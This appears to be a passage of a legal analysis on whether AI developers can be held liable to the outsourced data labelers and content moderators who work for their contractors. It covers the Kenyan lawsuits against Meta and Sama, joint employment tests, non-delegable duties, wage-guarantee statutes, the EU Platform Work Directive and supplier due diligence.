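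In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The settlement covered about 11,250 moderators in four states, or roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Each was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could get more. Facebook also agreed to offer tools that mute sound and show videos in black and white, and to require its contractors to provide counseling. It did not admit wrongdoing, and no judge ruled on whether it had been careless. The case shows that a client may find such a claim worth settling, but it sets no precedent that other workers can rely on.

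### Acting as an employer

Scola had a good reason not to call Facebook her employer. American workers generally cannot sue their employer for negligence, because workers' compensation replaces such claims, but they can sue another company that injured them. A worker seeking unpaid wages, however, must show that the company is an employer, since only an employer owes wages. Evidence that a company supervised a worker may therefore help a wage claim but hurt a negligence claim.

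Two companies can both be a worker's employer, which American lawyers call joint employment. For claims under the federal minimum wage law, many courts have used four questions from *Bonnette v. California Health and Welfare Agency* (1983): who could hire and fire the worker, who controlled the schedule and working conditions, who decided the rate and method of pay, and who kept the employment records. Courts look at the whole relationship, so a client company can be a joint employer even if it did not do all four.

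In data work, developers and contractors often share control. If Grace's account to Arends is accurate, Sama and Meta both monitored her shifts, which suggests that both had some control over her working conditions. A developer that can remove someone from a project nearly has the power to dismiss them, particularly if the contractor has no other work to offer. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes workers "placed on the bench," who are unpaid but must stay available. If a developer's software determines who is benched, the developer controls those workers' hours and income, but if a manager at the contractor benches them because orders are low, the developer looks more like an ordinary customer.

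The worker may have trouble getting the records. Kauna Malgwi, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, asked Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, for the personal data they held about her. Sama sent an incomplete set and did not mention sharing data with Meta, but Meta also sent her some, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. This suggests that Sama had passed her data to Meta, but it does not suggest that Meta used the data to manage her.

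Checking the quality of work is weaker evidence of control than checking attendance. In *Martinez v. Combs* (2010), strawberry pickers whose employer had failed to pay them sued the merchants who bought the fruit. The merchants' representatives had visited the fields and told pickers how to pack the strawberries, but the California Supreme Court held that the merchants were not employers because they did not control wages, hours or working conditions. A developer that scores the accuracy of labels could compare itself to those merchants, though less convincingly if the scores also determined how much each worker earned.

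Even a finding of joint employment may come too late to help. In January 2024 the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google had unlawfully refused to negotiate with YouTube Music workers it jointly employed with the outsourcing firm Cognizant. In January 2025 an appeals court threw out the ruling because Google's contract with Cognizant had ended, leaving nothing to negotiate.

### The lawsuits in Kenya

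Moderators in Nairobi have made the most ambitious attempt to hold a client responsible. The two main cases involve moderating Facebook posts, not training AI, but Sama was the contractor between Meta and the moderators, as it was for Grace.

Daniel Motaung, who came from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama, filed the first case on May 10, 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* sets out the claims. Motaung says that misleading advertisements, some for "call centre agents," drew people into the job without warning them what they would see, and that this amounted to forced labor and human trafficking. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression, and lost the job after trying to form a union. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. He wants compensation,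 and the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as Meta's employees have.

Meta's lawyers replied that the company "was not and has never been" Motaung's employer. Motaung's lawyers argued that Sama was Meta's agent because Sama's staff worked on Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software measured their screen time and movement during working hours.

The second case began on March 17, 2023, when Kiana Monique Arendse and 42 other moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, another outsourcing firm. Others joined later, for a total of about 185 in most reports. Sama was leaving content moderation and making the moderators redundant, and Meta had hired Majorel to take over. The moderators said that the redundancies were a sham meant to punish them for Motaung's lawsuit and that Majorel would not consider them for the new jobs. They also complained about pay, health care and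 the confidentiality agreements they had signed. Majorel said that it chose its own staff and that the Sama moderators were not the only people in the region who could do the work.

On June 2, 2023, Justice Ongaya of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court called Meta the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and Sama its agent. According to Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the judge reasoned that Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace and set the rules. Meta also supervised the moderators with digital tools, and it calculated and provided their pay based on their measured performance. Sama recruited and trained people, supplied the office and acted as a personnel department. Ongaya ordered the companies to keep the moderators' contracts in force until trial and to provide proper psychiatric care.

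This is the clearest judicial account so far of how a client's software could make the client an employer, but it relied on seriously incomplete evidence. Ongaya wrote that the companies had provided "little, no or scanty evidence" about their relationship, and he did not have the outsourcing contract. He had struck out Meta's sworn statement over formal defects. Sama had claimed that an unnamed contractor stood between it and Meta. Ongaya could reasonably hold the companies' silence against them to some extent, but the full contract might have led to different findings, especially on pay.

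The companies agreed to mediation in August 2023, but it collapsed in October. DW's *Kenya* reported that a judge found that December that Meta was not in contempt of court. Martha Dark, a director of Foxglove, a British rights group that supports the moderators, said the June ruling was still the most important because Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers."

On September 20, 2024, the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside "in its entirety," along with its orders. The three judges said that Ongaya had made a "grave error" by settling disputed facts before trial, when nobody had cross-examined the witnesses. They did not rule out that Meta was the employer. Majorel had told the court that the orders stopped it from doing the new work and forced it to make more than 200 of its own staff redundant.

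The same judges also rejected Meta's attempts to get out of both cases that day (*Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, Kenya Law, 2024). Meta objected that it was a foreign company. Mutemi answered that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya, earns money from them and pays the country's digital service tax. The judges held that whether Meta did business there, and whether it employed the moderators, were questions of fact that needed a full hearing. ABC News reported only this decision, while The Standard's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* also covered the lifting of the orders. Because the judges lifted the orders and left the employment question for a full hearing, the 2023 ruling does not prove that Meta is the employer.

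Meta then asked the labor court to suspend the second case while it went to Kenya's Supreme Court. The judge refused, according to Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. Justice Nduma Nderi was due to deliver rulings in both cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed them without setting a new date, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. Arendse said the long legal fight had made it harder for her to find work.

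The labor court may since have ruled in favor of 187 former moderators. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) summarizes an allAfrica report of April 27 saying so, but gives neither the orders nor the reasons. A final judgment against Meta would have been a major event, yet later coverage does not treat the matter as settled. In November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) still described a legal fight over whether Meta can distance itself from people it never formally employed. It is safer to assume that the April decision did not settle who the employer was.

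The medical evidence has grown since Sama appealed the 2023 ruling. At that time, its lawyer said the moderators had produced only one medical report, about insomnia. They have since filed diagnoses for a large group, and at least 40 of them were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. News Central TV's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* quotes a doctor who found many of them in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped the work. These findings make it hard to argue that nobody was ill, but they do not establish whether Meta's software, Sama's management or the material itself was to blame, which a trial would have to decide.

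A newer lawsuit concerns work closer to AI development. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reported on August 3 that 30 people were suing Meta and Sama over work that included labeling images, audio and video to train Meta's AI. Some of the material came from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. A worker identified as MAE said that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, that this was not in his job description, and that he got no support. The plaintiffs want the court to cancel their non-disclosure agreements and award them 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. Muthoni also gives the demand as 100 million shillings each, which would total only 3 billion for 30 people.

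The documents they filed may matter more than the sums. One appears to be a manual for training the AI, and others record working hours and breaks. According to these records, by January 14, 2026, the working day had grown from seven hours to eight hours and 26 minutes, and the break had shrunk from 46 minutes to 30. If Meta wrote the manual, that would prove little by itself, since a customer can specify what it wants. But if Meta also set the schedule, the group would have good evidence that Meta controlled working conditions.

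MAE lost his job on April 30, two weeks after Sama announced it would cut 1,108 jobs because it had lost its contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). MAE believes the real aim of the layoffs was to frustrate the workers' complaints. A Spanish union makes a similar accusation in a case against Meta and the Canadian outsourcing firm Telus, which dismissed 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). The union says the layoffs were retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights, though the larger unions had agreed to the terms of the layoffs.

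Retaliation will be difficult to prove against the client in either country. A company can usually end a supply contract for any commercial reason, and the contractor then really does have less work. The claimants would need messages or other evidence that Meta left because of the complaints. They would also have to show that the law protects workers against such a decision by a company other than their formal employer.

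Kenya's courts have so far decided that Meta must defend itself in the cases. They have not finally decided whether Meta employed anyone at Sama, was careless, or owes a moderator money.

### Suppliers at a greater distance

Individual moderators worked with Meta's tools and under its rules every day. A developer that only places orders with a contractor is more like a retailer buying from a foreign factory, and courts have dealt with several cases involving such retailers.

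In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in California. Its supply contracts included a code of conduct that required factories to obey local laws on wages, hours and forced labor, and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect them. The workers said Wal-Mart knew factories were breaking the code, that only 8 percent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that its short deadlines and low prices forced suppliers to break the rules.

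The federal appeals court dismissed the case without a trial. The code imposed duties on the suppliers, and Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect and to cancel orders, but it had not promised the workers that it would do either, so they could not enforce the code as a promise to them. The court also held that Wal-Mart was not a joint employer, because prices, deadlines and quality standards are normal parts of a supply contract and do not amount to day-to-day control of a factory's staff. The court saw no basis for a duty to prevent the workers' mistreatment, because Wal-Mart lacked that control and had not undertaken to protect them.

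Google and Amazon also have supplier standards, and under this reasoning a data worker could not sue them just because a contractor violated those standards. Such standards can still be useful evidence. If a developer investigated a violation, ordered the contractor to change its shifts and got the shifts wrong, the worker could complain about what the developer did without having to treat the standards as a promise.

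English courts have been more willing to let such cases continue. *Begum v Maran* (2021) concerned Khalil Mollah, a Bangladeshi worker who fell to his death in 2018 while breaking up an oil tanker in Chattogram. His widow sued Maran (UK), a shipping company linked to the tanker's former owner, in London. The tanker had passed through a middleman, but she alleged that Maran knew from the price and the market that it would end up on a Bangladeshi beach, where shipbreaking was notoriously dangerous. The contract required the buyer to choose a safe yard, but she alleged that both sides knew the buyer would ignore this.

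A company does not usually owe a duty to protect strangers from someone else's carelessness. An exception applies if the company helped create the danger, and the Court of Appeal thought Maran had arguably done so by sending the ship to such a place. The court did not decide whether Maran owed Mollah a duty or whether the claim was brought too late.

This model is more promising for data workers than a general complaint about low prices. Suppose a developer sends thousands of videos of child abuse to a contractor, knowing that the contractor has no counselors and that the price is too low to pay for any. The developer has itself supplied the dangerous material and knows who will have to watch it. The comparison is weaker when workers label ordinary images of traffic lights, even if they earn very little.

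*Limbu v Dyson* is about a company's influence over its suppliers. Twenty-four migrants from Nepal and Bangladesh, one of them represented by his estate, sued companies in the Dyson group over alleged forced labor and abuse at Malaysian factories that made parts for its appliances. Dyson did not own the factories and denied liability. The workers argued that Dyson had a high degree of control over production and conditions there, imposed its own labor standards, and knew or should have known about the abuse.

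Supporters of this view could draw on *Vedanta v Lungowe*, in which the UK Supreme Court considered in 2019 when a parent company might owe a duty to people harmed by its subsidiary. Publishing a group-wide policy may not be enough, but the parent may owe a duty if it takes active steps to enforce the policy through training and supervision. It may even owe one if it publicly claims to supervise the subsidiary but does not. It is not yet clear how far this applies to an independent supplier, which a client cannot direct as easily as a parent can direct a subsidiary.

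*Limbu* has not settled whether Dyson owed the workers a duty. The High Court had decided that the case belonged in Malaysia, but in December 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed it to continue in England, partly because Dyson's managers there had set the policies at issue and the workers would have had trouble affording a case in Malaysia. The Supreme Court refused to hear Dyson's appeal in May 2025. These decisions were only about where to hold a trial.

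### Looking away

If control creates liability, a developer can reduce its liability by giving up control. It could stop tracking workers' breaks, cancel visits to the contractor's office and order labels in bulk at the lowest price. The workers could then be worse off, because nobody from the developer would notice if they had no counselor.

This objection is serious, and some of the law supports it. In *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002), a crane operator in California died when his crane tipped over after he had pulled in its stabilizers to let traffic pass. The state transportation department, which had hired his employer, knew that he did this and had the power to stop it. The state's supreme court held that the department was not liable, because allowing an unsafe practice was not the same as contributing to it. The court added that a client could be liable if it promised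 a particular safety measure and failed to carry it out, which gives cautious clients a reason to avoid making such promises.

One reply is that a careful client has little to fear from the rule on retained control. A developer that limits exposure to violent videos and pays for counseling is less likely to injure anyone, and if someone falls ill anyway, its care is a defense. This reply is convincing for injury claims but less so for joint employment, because a court can make a client pay unpaid wages even if the client managed the schedule sensibly and kindly. A developer worried about wage claims therefore has a reason to avoid controlling how the contractor's workers do their jobs.

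Another reply is that developers need much of the control they have. They provide software, test workers and restrict access because they want labels that follow a detailed guide and want to keep unreleased products secret. Giving up this control would make the data worse. However, a developer can check the accuracy of labels without recording bathroom breaks, and it might drop only the supervision that brings it into close contact with workers. Some workers would welcome that if it ended intrusive monitoring.

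A developer can also be liable for misconduct it did not know about. A company that hires a contractor without asking about an obvious danger may have chosen carelessly, and under *Vedanta* a company that publicly claims to supervise may be liable for failing to do so. But a Californian developer that buys a finished dataset, makes no promises and hears no complaints will rarely be liable to the contractor's employees for careless selection, careless control or unpaid wages, even if the people who made the dataset were badly treated. Those who find that unacceptable need a rule that does not depend on control, such as a duty the developer cannot delegate or a law that makes it guarantee the workers' wages.

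## The view that developers should carry a non-delegable duty

Despite the name, a developer with a non-delegable duty could hire a contractor to do the work, but the developer would remain responsible for it. If the contractor's carelessness hurt someone, the developer would be liable, even if it had chosen a good contractor and supervised it well.

Suppose a developer hires a labeling firm with a good record, pays enough to cover counseling, and visits the firm every month. A manager at the firm cancels the counseling to meet a deadline, and a worker who watches violent videos all day develops post-traumatic stress disorder. The developer took reasonable care, so it was not negligent, and the firm is an independent business, so the developer is not vicariously liable. Under a non-delegable duty to protect the worker, the developer would be liable for the manager's carelessness. If the firm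 had taken every reasonable precaution and the worker had fallen ill anyway, neither company would be liable.

A non-delegable duty is attractive because it would give developers less reason to avoid learning about their contractors' misconduct. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating the risks of their models. The same could happen with contractors if whatever a developer finds out becomes evidence of its own fault. Under a non-delegable duty, the developer would be liable whether or not it knew, so canceling monthly visits to a contractor would not protect it from lawsuits.

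Courts do impose duties of this kind, but only in particular situations, and data work does not fit most of them.

### Dangerous work in American law

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists several exceptions to the independent-contractor rule for dangerous work. According to the California Supreme Court's *Toland v. Sunland Housing Group, Inc.* (1998), courts created these exceptions in the late 19th century so that an injured bystander could still be compensated if the contractor had no money.

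Sections 413 and 416 apply to work with a "peculiar risk," a danger that comes from the nature or location of the job and that a sensible client would take special precautions against. Under section 413, a client that fails to arrange for those precautions is liable if someone is hurt as a result. Section 416 makes the client liable even if it wrote the precautions into the contract and the contractor carelessly ignored them. In the *Restatement*'s examples, a client is not liable if its contractor's truck driver speeds, because every driver has to avoid that. But the client is liable if it hires someone to truck logs weighing several tons and the contractor does not anchor them properly.

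Section 427 covers inherently dangerous work, and courts can read it narrowly. In the New York Appellate Division's *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (2026), a dealer hired a transport company to deliver a 14-foot-wide shed, which struck a construction worker on the way. The trial judge thought moving such a large load was inherently dangerous. The appeal court disagreed, four to one, because an attentive driver could have done it safely. The court also quoted the newer *Restatement (Third)*, whose section 58 covers only activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes care.

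Labeling videos of murders seems a better candidate than moving a shed, since a worker can follow every instruction and still be harmed by the videos. A developer should also expect workers to need counseling or blurred images, so the work arguably has a peculiar risk too. The harm would have to be physical, though, as with a claim of careless hiring.

The greater obstacle is that the injured person works for the contractor. Timothy Toland, a subcontractor's employee, was helping to raise a framed wall on a housing development when it fell on him, and he sued the company in charge of the site. The California Supreme Court held that neither section 413 nor section 416 protects a contractor's own employees. The court pointed out, as it later did in *Camargo*, that workers' compensation covers such employees even if their employer is uninsured. It also thought it unfair to make a blameless client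 pay more than the careless contractor. Most states that have considered the question agree.

In *Tverberg v. Fillner Construction* (2010), the same court extended this rule to self-employed contractors, who have no workers' compensation, reasoning that they take responsibility for doing their own work safely. This is reasonable for a builder who can cover a hole before working beside it, but less so for someone on a labeling platform who cannot blur a video because another company controls the software.

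A duty can also be non-delegable because a statute imposes it. Under section 424 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a client that must by law provide certain safeguards is liable if its contractor fails to provide them. An insurer relied on this idea in the California Supreme Court case *Seabright Ins. v. US Airways* (2011). A contractor's employee was inspecting a US Airways conveyor that lacked guards required by safety regulations when it caught his arm. Littler's *California Supreme Court Resolves Who Is Responsible* reports that the court held that the airline had presumably delegated to the contractor its duty to provide the contractor's employees with a safe workplace, and that the doctrine of non-delegable duties did not apply. In a footnote, however, the court left open what would happen if a statute prevented the client from delegating that duty.

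In *Sandoval*, discussed above, the California Supreme Court confirmed that a client ordinarily hands over all responsibility for the safety of a contractor's workers. One exception applies if the client withholds critical information about a hidden danger. A developer that did not tell a contractor that a batch of videos showed child abuse might be liable under this exception, but for its own fault rather than the contractor's. The American exceptions therefore offer data workers little help, at least in California, though an outsider hurt by dangerous testing might have a better claim.

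### The five features in *Woodland*

English courts recognize a second kind of non-delegable duty, which depends on the defendant's relationship with the person harmed rather than on how dangerous the work is. In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury after getting into difficulty during a school swimming lesson. Essex County Council was responsible for her school, but the swimming teacher and lifeguard worked for an independent contractor. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if either of them had been negligent, and left the High Court to decide whether they had been.

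Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, put aside the cases about hazardous work, many of which he thought rested on arbitrary distinctions. The remaining cases had five features:

1. The claimant is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection.
2. The defendant already has a relationship with the claimant that puts the claimant in its custody or care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect the claimant.
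3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty itself or through others.
4. The defendant has given a third party a function that is an integral part of the duty, together with its care of the claimant and the control that goes with it.
5. The third party was careless in performing that function, not in some side matter.

The girl's case had all five. Her school had undertaken to teach and supervise her, and it handed both tasks to Stopford's staff during the lesson. The school would not have been liable for a careless zookeeper on a class trip, because it would not have put the zookeeper in charge of the pupils. In an earlier case, a council was not liable for a careless taxi firm that drove children to school, because the council only had to arrange and pay for the transport.

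### A traumatized worker

Suppose a labeling firm in Leeds employs a man to describe videos of killings. A developer supplies the videos and the software. The firm carelessly provides no counseling, the man develops post-traumatic stress disorder, and he sues the developer.

It is arguable whether the man is vulnerable enough, but a court could find that he is. Although he is an adult who can resign, unlike a prisoner or a young child, Sumption did not give a complete list of examples. Sumption also traced part of the doctrine to cases about employees, whom the courts had protected because they could not defend their own interests. The man depends on the developer for some of his protection, because only the developer can add a blur button to its software or warn him what is in the next batch.

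He is much less likely to show that he was in the developer's custody or care. His relationship is with the labeling firm, and the developer may not know his name. Sending him dangerous material could create an ordinary duty to take care not to injure him, as the widow argued in *Begum v Maran*, but that is different from a duty to look after him. In Sumption's example, the Ministry of Defence was not liable for the negligence of a hospital it had hired to treat soldiers and their families, because the army had only arranged the treatment.

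The man's case is stronger if the developer's software records his breaks and decides when he works. Sumption thought the essential element was control over the claimant, even if the defendant did not control the place where the injury happened. But the control must serve a function for which the defendant has accepted responsibility. A developer usually monitors workers to get its labels on time, and would say it never accepted responsibility for their health.

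The man has no say in whether anyone provides counseling, or who does. This meets the requirement about choice, but it doesn't help him much unless the developer already owed him protection.

The requirement about delegation fails for the same reason. The school already had a duty to supervise the girl when it hired Stopford. The developer hired the firm to do labeling that it had no duty to the man or anyone else to do, and the duty to keep him safe at work was the firm's from the start. The requirement could be met if the developer had promised counseling to everyone who labeled its videos and then paid the firm to provide it. Facebook's promise in its 2020 settlement to require its contractors to provide counseling is less useful because it resembles the council's duty to arrange a taxi.

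Finally, the firm must have been careless in performing the function it took over. If that function was looking after the man, failing to provide counseling would clearly count, but a supervisor spilling hot coffee on him probably would not, because the spill is incidental to that function. If the firm took over only labeling, he cannot meet this requirement either. His claim would probably fail, mainly because the developer never took him into its care.

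The labeling firm owes its worker a non-delegable duty. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1938), the House of Lords held that an employer must provide a safe system of work and remains liable even if it appoints a competent manager to do so. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), it applied the rule to work an employer had entrusted to another company. The firm therefore could not escape liability by leaving the worker's safety to the developer.

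If a court found that the developer was also the man's employer, the developer would owe him the same duty. This makes the dispute over whether Meta employed Sama's moderators more important. If a court that followed the English cases found that Meta did employ them, it could hold Meta liable for Sama's failure to protect them, even if Meta itself had been careful.

Supporters of a wider duty could borrow an argument from Lady Hale's concurring judgment in *Woodland*. She imagined three girls injured by careless staff in similar swimming lessons. One goes to a private school, one to a state school with its own swimming teachers, and one to a state school that hires a contractor. Hale thought the public would be puzzled if only the last girl could not sue her school. It may seem equally odd that a developer must provide a safe system of work for an employee who labels violent videos, but not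 for a contractor's worker who labels the same videos on the same software. The comparison is imperfect because each girl's school had accepted responsibility for her, while the contractor's worker has his own employer, which has a duty to protect him.

### Intentional harm and defective AI

Sometimes a contractor's staff harm someone on purpose. For more than 20 years, Australian courts followed *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), which held that an intentional crime could not breach a non-delegable duty. In February 2026, the High Court of Australia overturned that part of *Lepore* in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church*. It held a diocese liable for a priest's sexual abuse of a 13-year-old boy in 1969, but reduced the damages from A$636,480 to A$335,960. At least five of the seven judges agreed that intentional conduct can breach a non-delegable duty. Three of them reasoned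 that a person who deliberately injures a child in their care has obviously failed to take reasonable care of that child.

The decision matters more in Australia than it would in England, because Australian courts hold only employers vicariously liable. The UK Supreme Court had already taken a similar view of intentional wrongs in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017).

A non-delegable duty now covers more kinds of harm but is no easier to establish. The High Court of Australia requires the defendant to have undertaken the claimant's care, supervision or control, or to have taken on a particular responsibility for the claimant's safety. Three judges stressed that the diocese had put the priest in a position to form close relationships with children, and that only the diocese could in practice supervise him. A labeling firm is much better placed than the developer to prevent a supervisor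 at the firm from assaulting a worker.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, discussed non-delegable duties in a legal statement on AI harm in the summer of 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the statement is not binding. According to *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, the statement concerns English private law and harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce's consultation draft had covered only vicarious liability, and the law firm Mills & Reeve calls the discussion of non-delegable duties one of the most important additions.

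The UKJT legal statement's examples of non-delegable duties include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to its patients, and the duty of anyone whose work creates dangers on a highway (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). In the main example, a hospital trust buys a diagnostic tool from an AI developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the trust could still ask the developer to contribute to the compensation, and adds that non-delegable duties are rare.

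In that example the hospital, as the client, must answer for the developer, its supplier. A developer that owed someone a similar duty could not blame its labeling firm. But the statement concerns harm that AI systems cause, so it does not settle whether developers owe such a duty to the people who label their data.

### Strict liability under another name?

The legal scholar Glanville Williams attacked the whole doctrine of non-delegable duty in 1956. He saw it as strict liability in disguise, and complained that judges called a duty non-delegable without explaining why. He thought that the person at fault should pay, that contractors were "often far wealthier than their employers," and that too few went bankrupt to justify such complicated rules.

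Williams had a point that the non-delegable duty is vicarious liability in disguise. In *Toland*, the California Supreme Court observed that peculiar risk liability, although sometimes called a non-delegable duty, is in effect a form of vicarious liability. The *Restatement (Third)* openly calls this liability vicarious. *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, also finds the English reasoning unconvincing, but sees a case for holding clients vicariously liable for contractors now that businesses and public bodies outsource so much.

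One reply is that the liability is not absolute, because either the client or the contractor must have been careless. In *AA*, the judges added that the harm must be foreseeable, so the client can usually do something to make it less likely. They repeated an earlier judge's suggestions for schools, such as unannounced inspections and encouraging pupils to complain. A developer could adapt these for its contractors. This does not fully answer Williams, because a developer that did all this would still be liable for a single manager who ignored the rules.

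A better reply is that large organizations now often outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance, as Hale pointed out in *Woodland*. A client that has to pay can usually recover the money from the contractor, unless the contractor cannot afford to repay it. If the contractor described above, which expects $200,000 a year in claims, stays in business and repays the developer, the developer loses little beyond its legal costs. If the contractor closes with half of the claims unpaid, the developer has to pay $100,000 that the workers would otherwise have lost.

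A non-delegable duty mainly moves the risk of the contractor's insolvency from the injured worker to the client. This seems fair when the client is a large AI developer, because the developer can ask for proof of insurance before it signs a contract and the worker usually cannot. The risk of insolvency is also greater when a single client provides almost half of a contractor's revenue and can leave.

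Deciding who should pay would be harder if someone became ill after labeling violent videos for two developers, and neither developer's videos would have caused the illness alone. The taskforce's statement discusses a similar problem, in which two plants carelessly release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution past a threshold. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that English courts can sometimes hold a wrongdoer liable for materially contributing to the harm. Courts have mainly used this principle in cases of industrial disease and medical negligence, but it could arguably apply to data work too.

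### Statutes that make the client pay

A legislature can make clients liable for their contractors' wrongs without fitting data workers into categories that judges designed for pupils and patients. The Australian state of New South Wales did this for defective buildings. Under a 2020 law there, anyone who carries out construction work must take reasonable care to avoid losses from defects, and cannot meet this duty just by choosing a good subcontractor. In *Pafburn Pty Ltd & Anor v The Owners* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that a property developer and its head builder could not reduce their liability by shifting part of the blame to the firms they had hired.

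Property developers in New South Wales can still sue the firms they hire, but they bear the loss if those firms cannot pay, according to Mallesons' *Developer liability for defects in NSW*. Mallesons also reports that the dissenting judges thought a company that merely arranges for others to build has not carried out construction work. An AI developer would make the same argument about a similar law for data work, so the law would need to state that it covers companies that only buy the work.

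California already has a law of this kind for wages. Section 2810.3 of its Labor Code, in force since 2015, applies when a labor contractor supplies a company with workers for its usual business. The company shares liability for their unpaid wages and for any failure to provide workers' compensation insurance, whether or not it knew about the problem. The company can seek repayment from the contractor. The law exempts companies with fewer than 25 workers and those that use five or fewer contract workers at a time.

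The large AI developers are well above these limits, and rating chatbot answers is probably part of their usual business. But the work must also take place at the client's "premises or worksite." The law could cover someone like Selena Scola, who reviewed posts in Facebook's offices while working for a staffing firm. If the firm had failed to pay her for eight hours a week at $20 an hour, it would have owed her $8,320 after a year, and Facebook would have owed it too.

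People who rate answers at home would have a weaker claim. They could argue that the developer's online system is its worksite, but the statute refers to work "within or upon" the premises or worksite, which suggests a physical place. A developer could also argue that it bought finished ratings and nobody supplied it with workers. A rater in Nairobi probably could not use the law at all, since California's wage laws generally apply to work done in California.

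Section 2810.3 also bars clients from shifting their duties under the state's workplace safety law to the labor contractor. This looks like the kind of statute whose effect the court left undecided in the US Airways case. Someone in Scola's position could argue that the client's safety duty is non-delegable, but she would still need a safety rule that covers disturbing videos.

California's garment law, SB 62, goes further. Since 2022 it has made clothing brands guarantee the wages of the people who cut, sew and dye their clothes, however many contractors stand between them. A brand is liable even if it does not own or control the factory or know that it underpays. Lack of day-to-day control, which helped Wal-Mart in *Doe*, would therefore not protect a brand from a wage claim by California garment workers. The law also bans most piecework pay, in which workers earn a fixed amount for each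 item.

SB 62 covers only garment manufacturing, so it does not apply to AI developers, but it would be a good model for a law that did. A similar guarantee would let GlobalLogic's agency raters claim unpaid wages from Google. The legislature would have to decide how to treat people who work for several developers in one day, and whether to ban pay by the task, which is common on data work platforms. Such a law would not cover psychiatric injuries.

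The European Union's Platform Work Directive is the law most obviously relevant to online data work. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers platforms that organize work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and presumes that workers are employees when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. It could therefore apply to Scale's Outlier platform and to the European workers in noyb's complaints.

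Article 3 requires that workers who have a contract with an intermediary, a company that stands between them and a platform, get the same protection under the directive as workers who have a contract with the platform. Member states must create ways to ensure this, including joint liability "where appropriate," so workers' rights could differ between countries.

Article 3 would stop Scale from avoiding its obligations by having a smaller firm hire Outlier's workers. It does not make a developer that buys from Scale liable for what Scale owes those workers, because the developer is, in the directive's terms, only the recipient of the service.

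A developer that runs its own platform, as Microsoft does with UHRS, is in a different position. When a worker in France uses UHRS through Clickworker, Microsoft looks very much like the platform and Clickworker like an intermediary. Microsoft could reply that the directive defines a platform as a business that provides a service at someone else's request, whereas it uses the work for its own products. If a court rejected that argument, Microsoft would have to give the French worker the directive's protections even though Clickworker signed the contract. The workers in Cairo would still have no protection under the directive, which covers only work done in the EU.

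## The view that developers should have a duty to check their suppliers

Unlike the Platform Work Directive, a due diligence duty could protect the workers in Cairo, because it applies to the company that buys the work, wherever the workers live. The developer would have to look for abuses at its contractors and take reasonable steps to prevent or correct them. A regulator could fine a developer that never looked, even if no worker had sued.

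A duty to check suppliers would close a gap in claims based on fault, because a developer would break the law if it bought a finished dataset without asking any questions. But a developer that asked sensible questions and acted on the answers would have met its duty, even if the contractor cheated its workers.

### The steps of due diligence

Most due diligence laws borrow from two documents that are not legally binding. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published more detailed guidance in 2018.

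A developer that followed them would first list its contractors and their subcontractors and work out where serious harm was most likely, so an office where people watch videos of killings would come before one where they label traffic lights. It would then try to prevent the harm, perhaps by paying enough to cover counseling or allowing more time for each video. Next it would check whether this had worked, for example by comparing payroll records with the hours people were logged in. It would help to remedy any harm it had caused or contributed to, and it would report publicly on what it had done.

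How much the developer should do about a harm depends on how it was involved. If its own software forces people to watch violent videos at full size and they become ill, the developer may have caused the illness. If it sets a deadline that the contractor can meet only through unpaid overtime, it has contributed to the underpayment. If the contractor steals wages for its own reasons, the developer is linked to the theft only through their business relationship. It should then press the contractor to pay, but under the Guiding Principles it need not pay the workers itself.

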